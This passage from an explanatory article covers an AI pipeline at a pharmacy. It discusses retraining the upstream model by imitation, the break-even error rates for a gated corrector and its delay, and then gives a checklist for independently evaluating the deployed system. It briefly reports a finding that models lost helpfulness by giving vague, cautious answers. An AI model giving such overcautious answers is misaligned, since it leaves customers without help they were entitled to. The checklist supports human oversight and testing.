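Imitation was the only method that improved helpfulness for both models. Ji and colleagues attribute the losses in helpfulness to vague, cautious answers. Imitation is the obvious method for the pharmacy to try first, using only rewrites that pharmacists have approved. Otherwise the upstream model would learn the corrector's mistakes too.

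Retraining the upstream model can eventually make the corrector unnecessary. In the notation used earlier for the gate, the gated corrector removes e t r errors per draft and adds (1 − e) f d. At the pharmacy's rates, it removes more errors than it adds as long as more than about 0.04% of drafts are bad. But the upstream model learns only from errors that the corrector could repair, so the remaining errors will probably be harder to detect and repair. If the detector caught only 30% of them and the corrector repaired only 30% of the bad drafts it received, the break-even point would rise to about 0.33%.

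The delay is another drawback of the corrector, since every customer waits about two seconds and only a few get a rewrite. The operator can remove the corrector when repeat tests with and without it, using the retrained model and new requests, no longer show a worthwhile gain. The corrector may still be worth keeping if the rules change often, and the code that checks orders should stay either way.

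### A checklist for judging the finished system

- Ask for the counts of repaired, missed and newly damaged outputs, not just the net improvement.
- Find out who judged the outputs, whether they knew which version wrote them, and whether the same evaluator guided the corrector.
- For a claim of no failures, divide three by the number of independent trials. Do the same for each group of customers at special risk.
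- Compare the test requests with current traffic, including its languages, medicines and long conversations.
- Check that the test measured completed actions, and that nothing can reach the tool executor without passing the check in front of it.
- Look at the delay before the first visible text and at the 99th percentile, not only the average.
- Switch off the detector, the corrector and the final check in turn, and see what reaches the customer.
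- Give the system the wrong leaflet and see whether any component notices.
- Confirm that the versions now running are the ones that the operator tested, including prompts and indexes.
- Ask the operator to restore the previous version while you watch.
- Ask what result would lead the operator to remove the corrector.
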